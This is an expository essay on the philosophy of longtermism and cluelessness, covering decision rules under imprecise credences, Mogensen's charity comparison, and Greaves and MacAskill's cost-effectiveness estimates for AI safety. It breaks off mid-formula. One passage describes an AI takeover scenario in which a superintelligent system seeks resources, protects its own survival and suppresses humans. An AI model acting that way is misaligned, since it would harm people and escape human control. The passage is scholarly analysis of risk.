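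Suppose a donation has a guaranteed benefit of 1 and a long-run effect with an expected value from −10 to +10, depending on which function in the set one uses. Keeping the money is worth 0. The donation's total expected value then ranges from −9 to +11, and what the donor may do depends on the decision rule.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One precise credence, in the middle of the range | Give, since 1 is more than 0 |
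| Maximality: an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every function | Both giving and keeping are permissible |
| Restrictive: an option is permissible only if no alternative is better on any function | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluation: a verdict is determinate only if every function supports it | It is indeterminate whether either is permissible |
| Maximin: compare the lowest expected values | Keep, since −9 is less than 0 |
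| Hurwicz: give weight $w$ to the highest expected value and $1-w$ to the lowest | Give if $20w - 9 > 0$, that is, if $w$ is above 0.45 |

Under maximality, raising the sure benefit from 1 to 5 does not change the verdict, because the total, now −5 to +15, could still be negative. Giving becomes the only permissible choice if the sure benefit exceeds 10, or if research narrows the long-run range until its lower end is above −1. This improves on the deliberation ladder, where a person holds one opinion at a time and reverses it at each rung. Someone with imprecise credences holds the conflicting assessments together and can work out how much a new consideration would have to narrow the range to settle the choice.

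Greaves was looking for a rule that would explain the discomfort. Maximality did not seem to, because it lets the donor pick either option without worrying, as Buridan's ass could between two equally good piles of hay. The restrictive rule was little better, since if every option is wrong, the donor again has no reason to prefer one. She found supervaluation the most promising, because it implies that there is no determinate fact about which options are permissible, and the donor wants to choose a permissible one.

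She then raised a doubt about the whole account. Decisions about going to war, having children or giving up caffeine also involve conflicting reasons with no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make them without feeling clueless. So either the donors' unease is a kind of pathology, or imprecise credences do not explain it.

### The wish and the bednet

Mogensen drew a harsher conclusion in his working paper, which *The Philosophical Quarterly* later published. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. In 2013, Make-A-Wish let Miles Scott, who had just finished treatment for leukaemia, spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. The event cost the city about $105,000, which two philanthropists covered. An average wish costs about $7,500. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had estimated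 that the Against Malaria Foundation could achieve something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197, so the money for one average wish could achieve between two and ten such outcomes.

Effective altruists treat the choice as easy, and the philosophers Theron Pummer and Joe Horton have argued that people who are going to give anyway, and who have no special tie to either charity, are obliged to pick the more effective one. Mogensen's argument against this has three premises. First, nearly all the difference in expected value between the donations comes from their possible effects on the far future. Second, the evidence about those effects is so poor that a reasonable person's set of credence functions includes at least one on which the wish has the higher expected value. Third, the maximality rule may well be correct. If all three hold, someone who cares only about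 the impartial good need not prefer paying for bednets to paying for the Batman wish.

For the second premise he reviewed the evidence on population. Some studies find that births fall enough to offset the lives saved, and others find only a partial offset. A larger population may damage the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. These effects would change the chance of human extinction by a tiny amount, and with a large enough future at stake, a shift of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

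Mogensen admitted that he could not prove how wide the set must be. One proposal is that credences should spread over every chance that the evidence leaves open, but the philosopher James Joyce found a counterexample. Suppose someone draws a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. The drawn coin's bias is unknown, yet the probability of each side is exactly one half. The second premise therefore rests on intuition, which Mogensen thought strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who denies it.

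Mogensen acknowledged that maximality has problems of its own. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets offered one after the other. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while the second pays $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But for someone whose credence in the claim runs from, say, 10% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value at some credences in that range, so maximality permits her to decline both and forgo the $5.

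A narrower rule permits an option only if it is best on at least one function. It agrees with maximality when there are two options, but the two rules can disagree when there are three. Suppose that on one function population growth is harmful, so family planning is worth 10, bednets −5 and a wish 1. On another, growth is beneficial, so family planning is worth −5, bednets 10 and a wish still 1. The narrower rule forbids the wish because it is never best, while maximality permits it because neither rival beats it on both functions. Mogensen doubted that a donor could find such a dependable third option, because many sensible-looking programmes have done nothing or made things worse.

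The argument also applies to donors who try to improve the far future directly. Mogensen wrote that there is no good evidence, and no prospect of any, that efforts to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence or synthetic biology achieve their ultimate aims, so he doubted that his rule would make them obligatory. He was still inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings, but said he did not know how to set out a decision theory that supported them without playing down the uncertainty.

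### Whether AI safety could backfire

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill replied to several versions of the cluelessness worry. They agreed that a shopping trip has far-reaching effects that cancel in expectation. But money for AI safety has an intended effect, and they thought it overly pessimistic to claim that such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

They replied to Mogensen's kind of argument that a reasonable set of credences isn't wide enough to support it. They calculated that for AI safety spending to do less good than bednets, one might have to believe that only $10^{14}$ people will ever live, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that a billion dollars would reduce that risk by only 0.001% of its size. On those numbers, a billion dollars would save an expected $10^{14} \times 10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{4}$ lives, or 0.001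 lives per $100, against 0.025 for bednets. They called that combination of beliefs unreasonable, but were less sure that a reasonable set must exclude every credence function that contains it.

This calculation addresses the worry that the effects are too small, but Mogensen's argument requires only one probability function on which the effect is negative. A donor might think, for example, that better safety research makes AI products easier to sell and so brings dangerous systems sooner. Bostrom had worried in 2014 that even a helpful mailing list could do harm by speeding up AI. Greaves and MacAskill's case therefore depends on ruling out such possibilities or finding them clearly less likely than the intended effect. Under maximality, the second is not enough if the donor's credences about that comparison are imprecise.

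They made a better point about ambiguity aversion, the preference for gambles with known odds. Suppose someone holds a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. She can add a bet that pays $100 on black, either on the same draw or on a draw from an urn with fifty balls of each colour. Betting on the same draw has unknown odds, but combined with the bet she already holds, it guarantees her $100. Altruists should likewise care about the odds for the world, not the odds that they personally made a difference. This weakens the maximin verdict in the table above, where keeping the money is worth exactly 0. If the donor keeps the money, the world's prospects are still very uncertain, and a donation that helps most in the worst cases would raise the minimum.

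### Heuristics and robust satisficing

*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) begins with the decision whether to get up early. An early start might make someone more productive, and the extra work might influence a future politician. If long-run effects dominate expected value, this person doesn't know what to do and would need years of modelling to find out. Precise probabilities do not help much, because the answer might depend on whether rising early prevents a catastrophe with probability $10^{-16}$ and sleeping in prevents one with probability $10^{-14}$, and nobody can tell probabilities that small apart.

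They also criticized imprecise credences. They argued that a rule permitting any act that is best on at least one of a person's probability functions would let a clueless person do almost anything, including skipping work to poison pigeons in the park. They called this "callous liberalism". The objection also applies to Mogensen's maximality rule, which permits everything the first rule does and sometimes more.

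Their solution was to ask which way of deciding is rational, rather than which act is. If Frank buys the best available shares because mysterious voices told him to, he has made the right choice by an irrational method. Thorstad and Mogensen thought it fairly clear how people should decide in three cases. Someone with a billion dollars to donate should gather a great deal of evidence and model the long-run effects of the options aimed at the far future. Someone with five hundred dollars should let a better-equipped organisation choose, if possible. Someone wondering whether to get out of bed should think briefly about the day ahead.

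Part of the justification is that thinking takes time, but they also argued that more information can lead to worse decisions. Statisticians break down a model's expected error as

$$\text{expected error} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is a model's tendency to err in one direction, and variance is how much its predictions change with the data used to fit it. Adding the driver's weight to a model of how long cars last barely reduces the bias and raises the variance, so the predictions get worse. Simple rules keep the variance low. For instance, people who recognise the name of only one of two tennis players predict the winner quite well by picking that player.

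However, researchers can check predictions about tennis matches, whereas nobody has observed the effects of an early start over ten thousand years. Thorstad and Mogensen listed the lack of tests among their reasons to distrust long-run models, but it is just as good a reason to doubt that ignoring the long run works any better. *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a post that cites their paper, similarly questions the assumption that what works at a local scale also works at a longtermist one. The argument from effort still holds, and it is enough to justify ignoring the long run when deciding whether to get out of bed. It is a much weaker justification for a foundation, which can put in the effort.

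Large organisations have other tools, such as Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed for situations in which planners cannot agree on probabilities. In a flood-defence example from *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, analysts test possible walls against many plausible futures, use the results to think of new designs, revise the futures to bring out the differences that matter, and repeat. The associated norm, robust satisficing, is to choose an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures instead of the best option for the most likely future.

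Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examined two challenges to this norm: whether it relies on hidden probabilities, and why anyone should settle for an "acceptable" option instead of looking for the best one once robustness counts. The donation example shows why both are serious. If any total above −1 is acceptable, keeping the money passes on every function and giving does not. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reverses the advice, because keeping the money then always fails, while giving passes on the part of the range from 0.5 to 11, a little over half. To treat "a little over half" as a good score, the donor must count equal stretches of the range equally, which comes close to assigning them equal probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad looked for reasons to favour the norm in decision theory and in the theory of voting, where a rule must similarly combine conflicting rankings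 into one choice. They used these reasons to choose between different ways of stating the norm.

### Unawareness

All of these rules assume that the donor can list the possible futures. Bostrom's ladder was about considerations that nobody has thought of yet, a problem decision theorists call unawareness. Greaves and MacAskill discuss it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, using the example of a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages. She could not have known how much good she might do by hastening the scientific and industrial revolutions, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead. History gives people today reason to suspect that they are in a similar position.

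Greaves and MacAskill thought this called for no deep change in method. A decision-maker can add a "catchall" state to her model, standing for everything she has not thought of, and choose rationally given her current beliefs. She can also rationally compare the options she knows about, even if she has missed the best one.

Adding the catchall is easy, but giving it a value is hard. Suppose that giving beats keeping by 1 in all the futures the donor has thought of, and by an unknown amount $u$ in the catchall, which has probability $q$. The expected advantage of giving is

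$$(1-q) + q\,u,$$

which is negative whenever $u < -(1-q)/q$. With $q$ at 10%, giving is worse if $u$ is below −9, and with $q$ at 50% it is worse if $u$ is below −1. If she sets $u$ to zero because she has no evidence either way, the catchall never changes her decision. If she lets $u$ range widely, she is back with imprecise credences, and under maximality both options are permissible. Greaves and MacAskill considered their own estimates reasonable even after allowing for unawareness. That is a judgement, and someone who has climbed six rungs of Bostrom's ladder could reasonably make a different one. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, criticises Mogensen from the other side, for leaving out crucial considerations that are still unknown.

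If a donor sets aside every effect she is clueless about and decides on the rest, her answer can depend on how she divides up the effects. Charity evaluators set effects aside in a similar way when they count only malaria deaths. Imagine a donation that costs 1 and has two long-run effects, worth $x$ and $2 - x$, where $x$ could be anything from −10 to +10. Each effect could be good or bad, so a donor who sets both aside counts only the cost and keeps her money. But together the effects are worth exactly 2, so she should give. Anyone who defends setting effects aside therefore needs a principled way to say what counts as one effect.

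None of this work helps much with finding the considerations, which Bostrom's group had been trying to do. The papers on cluelessness mostly use practical questions as examples without trying to answer them. Mogensen cited four studies in which falling births offset the lives saved and three in which they did so only partly, and his argument required only that the studies disagree. A foundation that buys bednets would also want to know what further study might resolve the disagreement. Thorstad and Mogensen advise the billion-dollar donor to gather evidence, but she would still have to work out which evidence to look for.

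## The argument for strong longtermism, from 2019

Greaves and MacAskill released a draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* in September 2019, marked as work in progress, and a reworked version in June 2021. Bostrom had compared safety with speed, and Beckstead had argued from general principles. Greaves and MacAskill compared what $100 might do for the far future with what it does when it buys bednets. They thought the far-future benefits could be roughly estimated, and were so large that precision hardly mattered. A donor who follows the cluelessness debate may conclude instead that nobody can estimate what a grant does for the distant future.

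### The thesis and the benefit ratio

The axiological version of the thesis is about which options are best, and the deontic version is about what people ought to do. In 2021 the axiological version made two claims about the most important decisions that people face today:

1. Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future.
2. Any such option also does far more good in the far future than in the near future.

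Here, the far future means everything from some surprisingly distant point onward, such as 100 years from now. Benefits are gains over a status quo in which the money goes to waste, judged by what the chooser knows at the time rather than by how things turn out.

Both claims follow from a simpler condition, which Greaves and MacAskill call the benefit ratio. Let $N^*$ be the largest near-future benefit that any option offers, and $F'$ the largest far-future benefit on offer without net harm in the near future. The condition is that $F' \ge nN^*$ for some large $n$. Now take any option $x$ whose total benefit is at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the maximum. The maximum is at least $F'$, and the near-future part of $x$ is at most $N^*$, so its far-future benefit satisfies

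$$F(x) \ge (1-\varepsilon)F' - N^* \ge \big((1-\varepsilon)n - 1\big)N^*.$$

If $n$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, every option within 10% of the best does at least eight times as much good in the far future as any option can do in the near future. Each of these options also achieves at least 80% of $F'$, which implies the first claim if we exclude options that do net harm in the near future.

Under the proof, strong longtermism holds if at least one way of spending money has a far-future benefit many times $N^*$. Greaves and MacAskill based $N^*$ on bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They acknowledged that some speculative near-term project might do better, and they left out charities for farm animals to avoid comparing species.

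They applied the argument to a society deciding how to spend its resources, then to Shivani, a donor, and Adam, a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety research. For Shivani, they assumed that effects scale with money: if $1 billion lowers a risk by 1 in 120,000, then $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 12 billion. They thought diminishing returns were more likely than increasing ones, and diminishing returns would mean that a small gift lowers the risk by more than its proportional share.

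### How many people to expect

Greaves and MacAskill took six scenarios from Toby Newberry of the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | $10^{4}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | $10^{4}$ | $10^{14}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Solar System | $10^{8}$ | $10^{19}$ | $10^{27}$ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | $10^{7}$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{30}$ |
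| Milky Way | $10^{11}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{36}$ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | $10^{11}$ | $10^{34}$ | $10^{45}$ |

The argument depends on the expected number of future people, and the largest scenarios dominate that average. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds $10^{32}$ to it. Greaves and MacAskill concluded that any reasonable estimate is at least $10^{24}$. A 0.1% credence that people will settle the Solar System is enough by itself to reach that figure.

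Greaves and MacAskill had some sympathy with readers who don't want tiny credences in speculative scenarios to decide everything, so they also used a low estimate of $10^{18}$ expected future lives and a restricted one of $10^{14}$. The low estimate requires only a one-in-a-billion credence that people settle the Solar System. The restricted one gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. Thornley's *Summary*, written for the institute, also reaches $10^{14}$, by assuming a 0.1% chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth for a billion years.

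### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill use the name "washing-out hypothesis" for the claim that the predictable effects of present actions fade quickly. If it is true, a vast future gives nobody a reason to act. They accept it for many decisions but look for exceptions by picturing history as a path through all the states the world could be in. A persistent state is a region of that space where the world, once inside, is expected to stay for an extremely long time. Suppose two such regions differ in value, the world is in neither but may soon settle into one, and someone can change the odds of which one it will be. The effect then lasts as long as the world stays there.

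Extinction is the obvious example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is another, if humanity's expected future is as long as estimated above.

Their other example was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. In a takeover scenario, such a system seeks resources, guards against threats to its survival, and kills or permanently suppresses humans. In an entrenchment scenario, an authoritarian country builds it first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellion, and an AI army removes the risk of a coup. Before dying, the ruler hands power to an AI successor programmed with his goals. Because software can copy itself, the regime need not end through old age or a disputed succession.

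The two examples differ in their moral assumptions. Preventing extinction matters enormously only if it is good that additional happy people exist. In the AI scenarios, a large population, perhaps mostly digital minds, exists either way, and the question is how well its members live. Someone who thinks the future will be bad on balance has no reason to prevent extinction, but does have a reason to improve the lives of whoever exists.

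### Three estimates

Each estimate divides a reduction in risk by its cost and multiplies by the expected number of future people, $E$:

$$\text{lives per } \$100 = \frac{\text{reduction in risk}}{\text{cost}/\$100} \times E.$$

For asteroids, Greaves and MacAskill started from a 1-in-150-million chance that an object at least 10 km wide hits Earth in the next hundred years. They assumed that a hit would cause extinction 1% of the time, and that advance warning would cut that chance by 5%, through deflection, bunkers and food stores. Multiplying the three gives a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion. Finding every remaining object of that size would cost at most $1.2 billion, so each $100 lowers the risk by about $2.8 \times 10^{-19}$. With $10^{24}$ expected people, that is about 280,000 lives, which they round to 300,000.

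For pandemics, they used work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose three methods gave estimates of the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. They set aside the method with the highest estimate as flawed and took the geometric mean of the other two, about 1 in 22,000. Spending $250 billion on health systems would remove at least 1% of that risk.

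For AI, they said no hard quantitative evidence exists. Expert judgements of the chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century tended to fall between 1% and 10%, and they used 0.1% as a highly conservative figure. They then estimated that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes.

| | Asteroid detection | Pandemic preparedness | AI safety |
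|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.2 billion | $250 billion | $1 billion |
| Risk this century | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of the risk removed | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Reduction in risk | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Reduction per $100 | $2.8 \times 10^{-19}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-16}$ | $10^{-12}$ |
| Lives per $100 if $E = 10^{24}$ | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
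| Lives per $100 if $E = 10^{18}$ | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| Lives per $100 if $E = 10^{14}$ | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |
| Expected people needed to match bednets | $9 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ |

The last row, which the paper doesn't include, is 0.025 divided by the reduction per $100. On the restricted estimate, asteroid detection does about a thousandth as much good as bednets, pandemic work does slightly less good than bednets, and AI safety does 4,000 times more. For AI safety to match bednets, 25 billion people would need to live after the next hundred years, which would take two and a half centuries at ten billion per century. On these figures, the case for AI safety holds even without space settlement, digital minds or a particularly long future. But it depends on the two guesses about AI being within a factor of a few thousand of the truth, and on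 the work doing more good than harm, which writers on cluelessness question.

Of the interventions considered, asteroid detection has the best evidence but the smallest estimated benefit. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit Earth, and NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that the survey lowered extinction risk by at least $5 \times 10^{-16}$ per $100, or 0.05 lives on the restricted estimate, twice the bednet figure. The remaining search is about 1,800 times less cost-effective, because NASA has already found most of the large objects. Even the asteroid estimate relies on assumed figures of 1% and 5%.

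All three estimates multiply a reduction in one century's risk by the whole expected future, $E$. This works only if $E$ already accounts for the risks of later centuries, and $E$ is far smaller in models where the risk stays high forever.

Greaves and MacAskill added that Shivani or a government could pay for research into what works, or save the money in a fund with a longtermist mission. To show that funds can last, they cited the £1,000 that Benjamin Franklin put in trust for each of Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. By 1990, Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. A sceptic therefore has to hold that nothing useful is available now, that nothing will turn up later, and that research would find nothing. This makes scepticism harder to defend, but the argument relies on later trustees and governments using the money or the findings well. As evidence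 that long-lived funds are not just lucky survivors, Greaves and MacAskill said they knew of no large number of failures, which is weaker evidence than a count.

### From the draft to the published chapter

The 2019 draft defined the axiological thesis more loosely. It held that in a "wide class of decision situations" the best option is among a fairly small subset of options whose effects on the very long run are best, so short-run effects are little more than tie-breakers. The 2021 version covers only the most important decisions, but it includes a proof. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a shorter statement by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, makes the claim for "many situations".

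Greaves and MacAskill also changed their population figure. In 2019 they assumed $10^{15}$ future people, based on a 1% chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth for a billion years. They also assumed that $1 billion would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, which made a $10,000 gift worth 100,000 lives, compared with about three if spent on bednets. In 2021 they kept the same reduction in risk but calculated it as a 1% cut to a 0.1% risk, so a critic can dispute each number separately. Their main estimate of the future population, $E$, was much larger, which made the same gift worth $10^{14}$ lives.

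The draft included more ways to change the future. In one, Shivani thinks a world government has a 1% chance of forming within a century. Grants of $1 billion would raise average wellbeing under it by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. The expected gain is $10^{15} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{7}$ lives, or 100 for her $10,000. The draft also covered climate change and faster progress, which the 2021 version leaves out of its main examples.

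The draft considers the speed of progress, which was Bostrom's subject. Bringing all progress forward by a year adds one year at the final level of value and removes one at today's level. The gain is small if living standards level off soon, and huge if the last generations are far more numerous or better off. But if faster progress also brings the end a year closer, there is no gain. Ord later developed a general framework of this sort in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. In that framework, the value of the future is the area under a curve, and the value of an action is the area between the old curve and the new.

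Greaves and MacAskill also changed their minds about the argument's weakest point. In 2019 they called the washing-out hypothesis the most serious objection, but in 2021 they named the cost-effectiveness numbers, cluelessness and fanaticism instead.

Oxford University Press published the argument in 2025 as a chapter of the open-access volume *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025). The chapter still defends both versions of the thesis and still compares humanity to a teenager whose choices will shape the rest of her life. Other chapters, by Emma Curran, Charlotte Unruh and Stefan Riedener, challenge the deontic version.

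### From what is best to what one ought to do

Many philosophers deny that people must always do whatever is best. They recognise side-constraints, such as a ban on torture, which hold even when breaking them would do more good. They also recognise prerogatives, which permit people to favour their own lives, families and projects. Greaves and MacAskill therefore needed a further argument, which they called the stakes-sensitivity argument:

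1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraints apply and the prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. In the most important decisions that people face today, all of these conditions hold.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

If near-best options are also near-best for the far future, the deontic thesis follows. To support the first premise, Greaves and MacAskill cited the widespread criticism of Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life. They also noted that people accept a duty to give up luxuries and take risks in wartime. For the second premise, they argued that a donor who switches charities, or a graduate who switches careers, usually gives up little and violates no one's rights. They denied that the argument could justify atrocities, because serious constraints would still hold and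 some harmless option would nearly always do about as much good.

The 2019 argument was bolder, relying on the principle that when the stakes are very high, constraints and prerogatives tend to give way, so one ought simply to do what is best. Mogensen argued in *Staking Our Future* that there are strong grounds to reject that principle. He also used the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit had made famous. A large policy, like the road crossing in Greaves's example, changes who comes into existence. If a worse policy leads to a poorer future whose inhabitants still have lives worth living, they can't complain that it harmed them, because they wouldn't have existed under the better policy. A future could then be much worse without being worse for anyone, and Mogensen doubted that this kind of badness overrides people's ordinary freedom to pursue their own ends.

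Greaves and MacAskill replied that this objection proves too much. They argued that governments plainly ought to act on climate change, even though most of its expected damage will fall on people not yet born and any serious climate policy changes who those people are. The reply shows that effects on people whose identities depend on the choice have some moral weight, but not that these effects add up without limit, so that $10^{24}$ of them outweigh any competing claim. The deontic thesis requires something closer to that stronger claim.

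Curran's objection concerns aggregation, the adding up of small benefits to many people. Anti-aggregationists hold that no number of lollipops, each enjoyed by a different person, could justify letting someone die. On an ex ante version of this view, what matters is how much each person's prospects improve. It implies that we should save Alice for certain rather than save one person picked by lottery from a million others, because each of the others has only a one-in-a-million chance of benefiting.

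In the AI estimate, a gift of $4,000 lowers the risk of catastrophe by $4 \times 10^{-11}$, so no future person's prospects improve by more than 1 part in 25 billion. The same $4,000 spent on bednets saves about one child among many hundreds of recipients. Curran argued that future people's claims on such projects are extremely weak, whether judged by prospects or by outcomes. PhilPapers, an online bibliography of philosophy, lists her work under views of partial aggregation, on which small claims add up against other small ones but cannot outweigh a much larger one.

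Greaves and MacAskill gave two answers to anti-aggregationism. In 2019 they noted that anti-aggregationist preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, whereas the relation "better than" cannot. Anti-aggregationism is therefore most plausible as a view about what one ought to do, which does not threaten the axiological thesis. In 2021 they pointed out that a Briton who fought in the Second World War, or someone who votes or cuts their carbon footprint, also gives any one other person only a tiny expected benefit, yet some of these acts are clearly required.

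Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge a gap in that second answer in a footnote, where they report an anonymous referee's point that none of the examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. Someone who accepts partial aggregation can say that voting is a duty because only an hour of the voter's time weighs against it, and still deny that Shivani should let a child die of malaria for the sake of tiny improvements in everyone's prospects. The 2021 premises do not cover this conflict, because they list only constraints on the agent and costs to the agent, and the child's claim is neither. As the 2019 draft noted, however, an ex ante view also counts against bednets, since each recipient's chance of being saved is small, and favours cash payments to people chosen in advance.

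### Compared with *Astronomical Waste*

| | Bostrom, 2003 | Greaves and MacAskill, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to safety | Faster technological progress | Bednets |
| Value of additional people | Main result needs the total view or something close to it | Extinction cases need a similar view; AI cases need only that better lives are better |
| Space settlement | Source of the value at stake | Optional, at least for AI |
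| Attitude to risk | Maximise expected value | Expected value, with a reply to risk-averse views |
| Discounting future wellbeing | Must be small | No discounting, which they call near-essential |
| Effect of an action on risk | A hypothetical percentage point | An estimate per $100 |

Because Greaves and MacAskill compared against bednets instead of speed, the population figure no longer cancelled out, and they had to estimate it.

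They explained the assumption about discounting more fully than Bostrom had. Suppose wellbeing counts for 1% less with each year of delay, and the population stays constant forever. Everything after the first century, though infinite in duration, then adds up to about 37% of the total, or 58% of what the first century is worth. (The 2019 draft says a third of what the first century is worth, apparently a slip.) They accepted that the argument fails at even a modest positive discount rate, and relied on the fact that nearly all moral philosophers, and a good number of economists, reject any positive rate.

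Greaves and MacAskill did less to support the claim that the argument survives other views of population. Someone who holds a person-affecting view may well agree that safer AI would improve future lives, but the figure of a trillion lives per $100 assumes the total view. Greaves and MacAskill did not work out what the same spending would be worth on any other view. They dismissed the narrowest person-affecting views as implausible because those views imply that two futures with different inhabitants cannot be compared at all.

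Risk aversion may even help Greaves and MacAskill's case, because avoiding catastrophe becomes more important if losses matter more than equal gains. The argument weakens only for donors who fear that their own gift will achieve nothing, a concern Greaves and MacAskill rejected for the same reason they gave when discussing ambiguity.

### How far the thesis reaches

If strong longtermism applied to every choice, it would affect decisions about hospitals, schools and whether to have children. In the 2019 draft, a funder called Sophie compares deworming programmes in two countries. The first treats more children per dollar, but the second country's economy is growing faster, so gains in income there compound for longer and may reverse the ranking. This example covers decades, and the draft claims only that similar points likely hold over millennia. The 2021 version describes it as possible,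 but "far from obvious", that strong longtermism applies much more widely.

In *The Scope of Longtermism*, David Thorstad, then a philosopher at the institute, argued that in most decisions expected long-term benefits do not outweigh all short-term effects. This is compatible with the 2021 thesis, which requires only one excellent option. Asteroid detection might beat bednets even if no choice between two clinics has any predictable effect a thousand years from now. A health minister who can fund only clinics could then accept Greaves and MacAskill's whole argument without changing how she spends her budget.

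Greaves and Tarsney describe this gap more generally in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. The standard arguments concern a few risks, a few kinds of decision and the value of a little more spending now. On an expansive view, there are many ways to improve the far future, they settle nearly every choice, and they would continue to do so after society had invested heavily in them. Greaves and Tarsney reached no firm conclusion about which form is more plausible. In a 2021 footnote, Greaves and MacAskill said they weren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects. Asteroid detection gives one reason to doubt it, since another $1.2 billion would complete the search for the largest objects.

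Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggested that the standard case may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. A government can change the odds of a catastrophe much more than one person can, so the tiny probabilities are less of a worry. That makes a finance ministry a better audience for this research, though a ministry, unlike Shivani, has legal duties to present citizens.

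The reach of the thesis also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The AI estimate covers any outcome at least as bad as extinction, which requires some way to identify such outcomes. In *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), Greaves surveyed possible definitions. One choice is whether to define a catastrophe by how history actually turns out or by the prospects at the time. A definition based on prospects must also specify whether the loss is of potential or of expected value, and whose probabilities to use.

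If a worldwide tyranny had a one-in-a-million chance of ever collapsing, humanity would keep its potential to recover but lose nearly all of its expected value. Bostrom's maxipok rule would count that tyranny as an "OK outcome" if existential catastrophe were defined as a loss of potential. Defining it as a loss of expected value avoids this, but then a discovery that the Sun would burn out much sooner than astronomers had thought could count as a catastrophe, even though only people's knowledge had changed. The choice of definition also affects how to interpret estimates of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill cited a survey of 352 AI researchers and another of attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks, both with a median of 5%. The two figures support each other only if both groups had the same kind of outcome in mind.

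## Tiny probabilities and fading effects, 2019–2025

Greaves and MacAskill valued a gift by multiplying a change in risk by the number of people who might live afterwards, as Bostrom had done in 2013. This calculation assumes that the change lasts as long as those people do, and that one chance in a trillion of saving a trillion lives is worth as much as saving one life for certain. Between 2019 and 2023, philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute and their visitors examined both assumptions.

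### How long an effect lasts

Suppose someone brings about a change worth $b$ per year, and an event that would cancel it arrives at an average rate of $r$ per year. The chance that the change has survived for $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$, so its total expected value is

$$\int_0^\infty b\,e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{b}{r}.$$

If the effects of a change fade at an annual rate $r$ of one in a thousand, the change is worth a thousand years of benefit, even if humanity lasts for a billion. The rate works like a discount rate, although later people count as much as earlier ones.

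Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2023, used this idea to compare two grants of $1 million. One pays for public health in poor countries, and the other for work that makes human extinction less likely, such as research on pandemics. Two kinds of event could cancel the second grant's effect. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the grant had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take its place.

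Tarsney chose most of his figures to be unfavourable to longtermism. Based on GiveWell's estimates, he assumed the health grant would add 10,000 years of healthy life. For the other grant, he assumed that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of lasting that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of that total effort, so it would raise the chance by $2 \times 10^{-14}$.

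If humanity stays on Earth and continues at about today's scale, living six billion healthy years each year, then $b$ is $2 \times 10^{-14} \times 6 \times 10^{9}$, or about one hour of healthy life per year. To match the health grant, $b/r$ must reach 10,000 years, so $r$ must be below $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$, or less than one cancelling event every 83 million years. Tarsney thought this extremely demanding, since other intelligent species might evolve more often than that.

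In his other model, people begin to settle the stars a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, and an average star supports 300 million people. If the yearly benefit is $a t^3$, the total is

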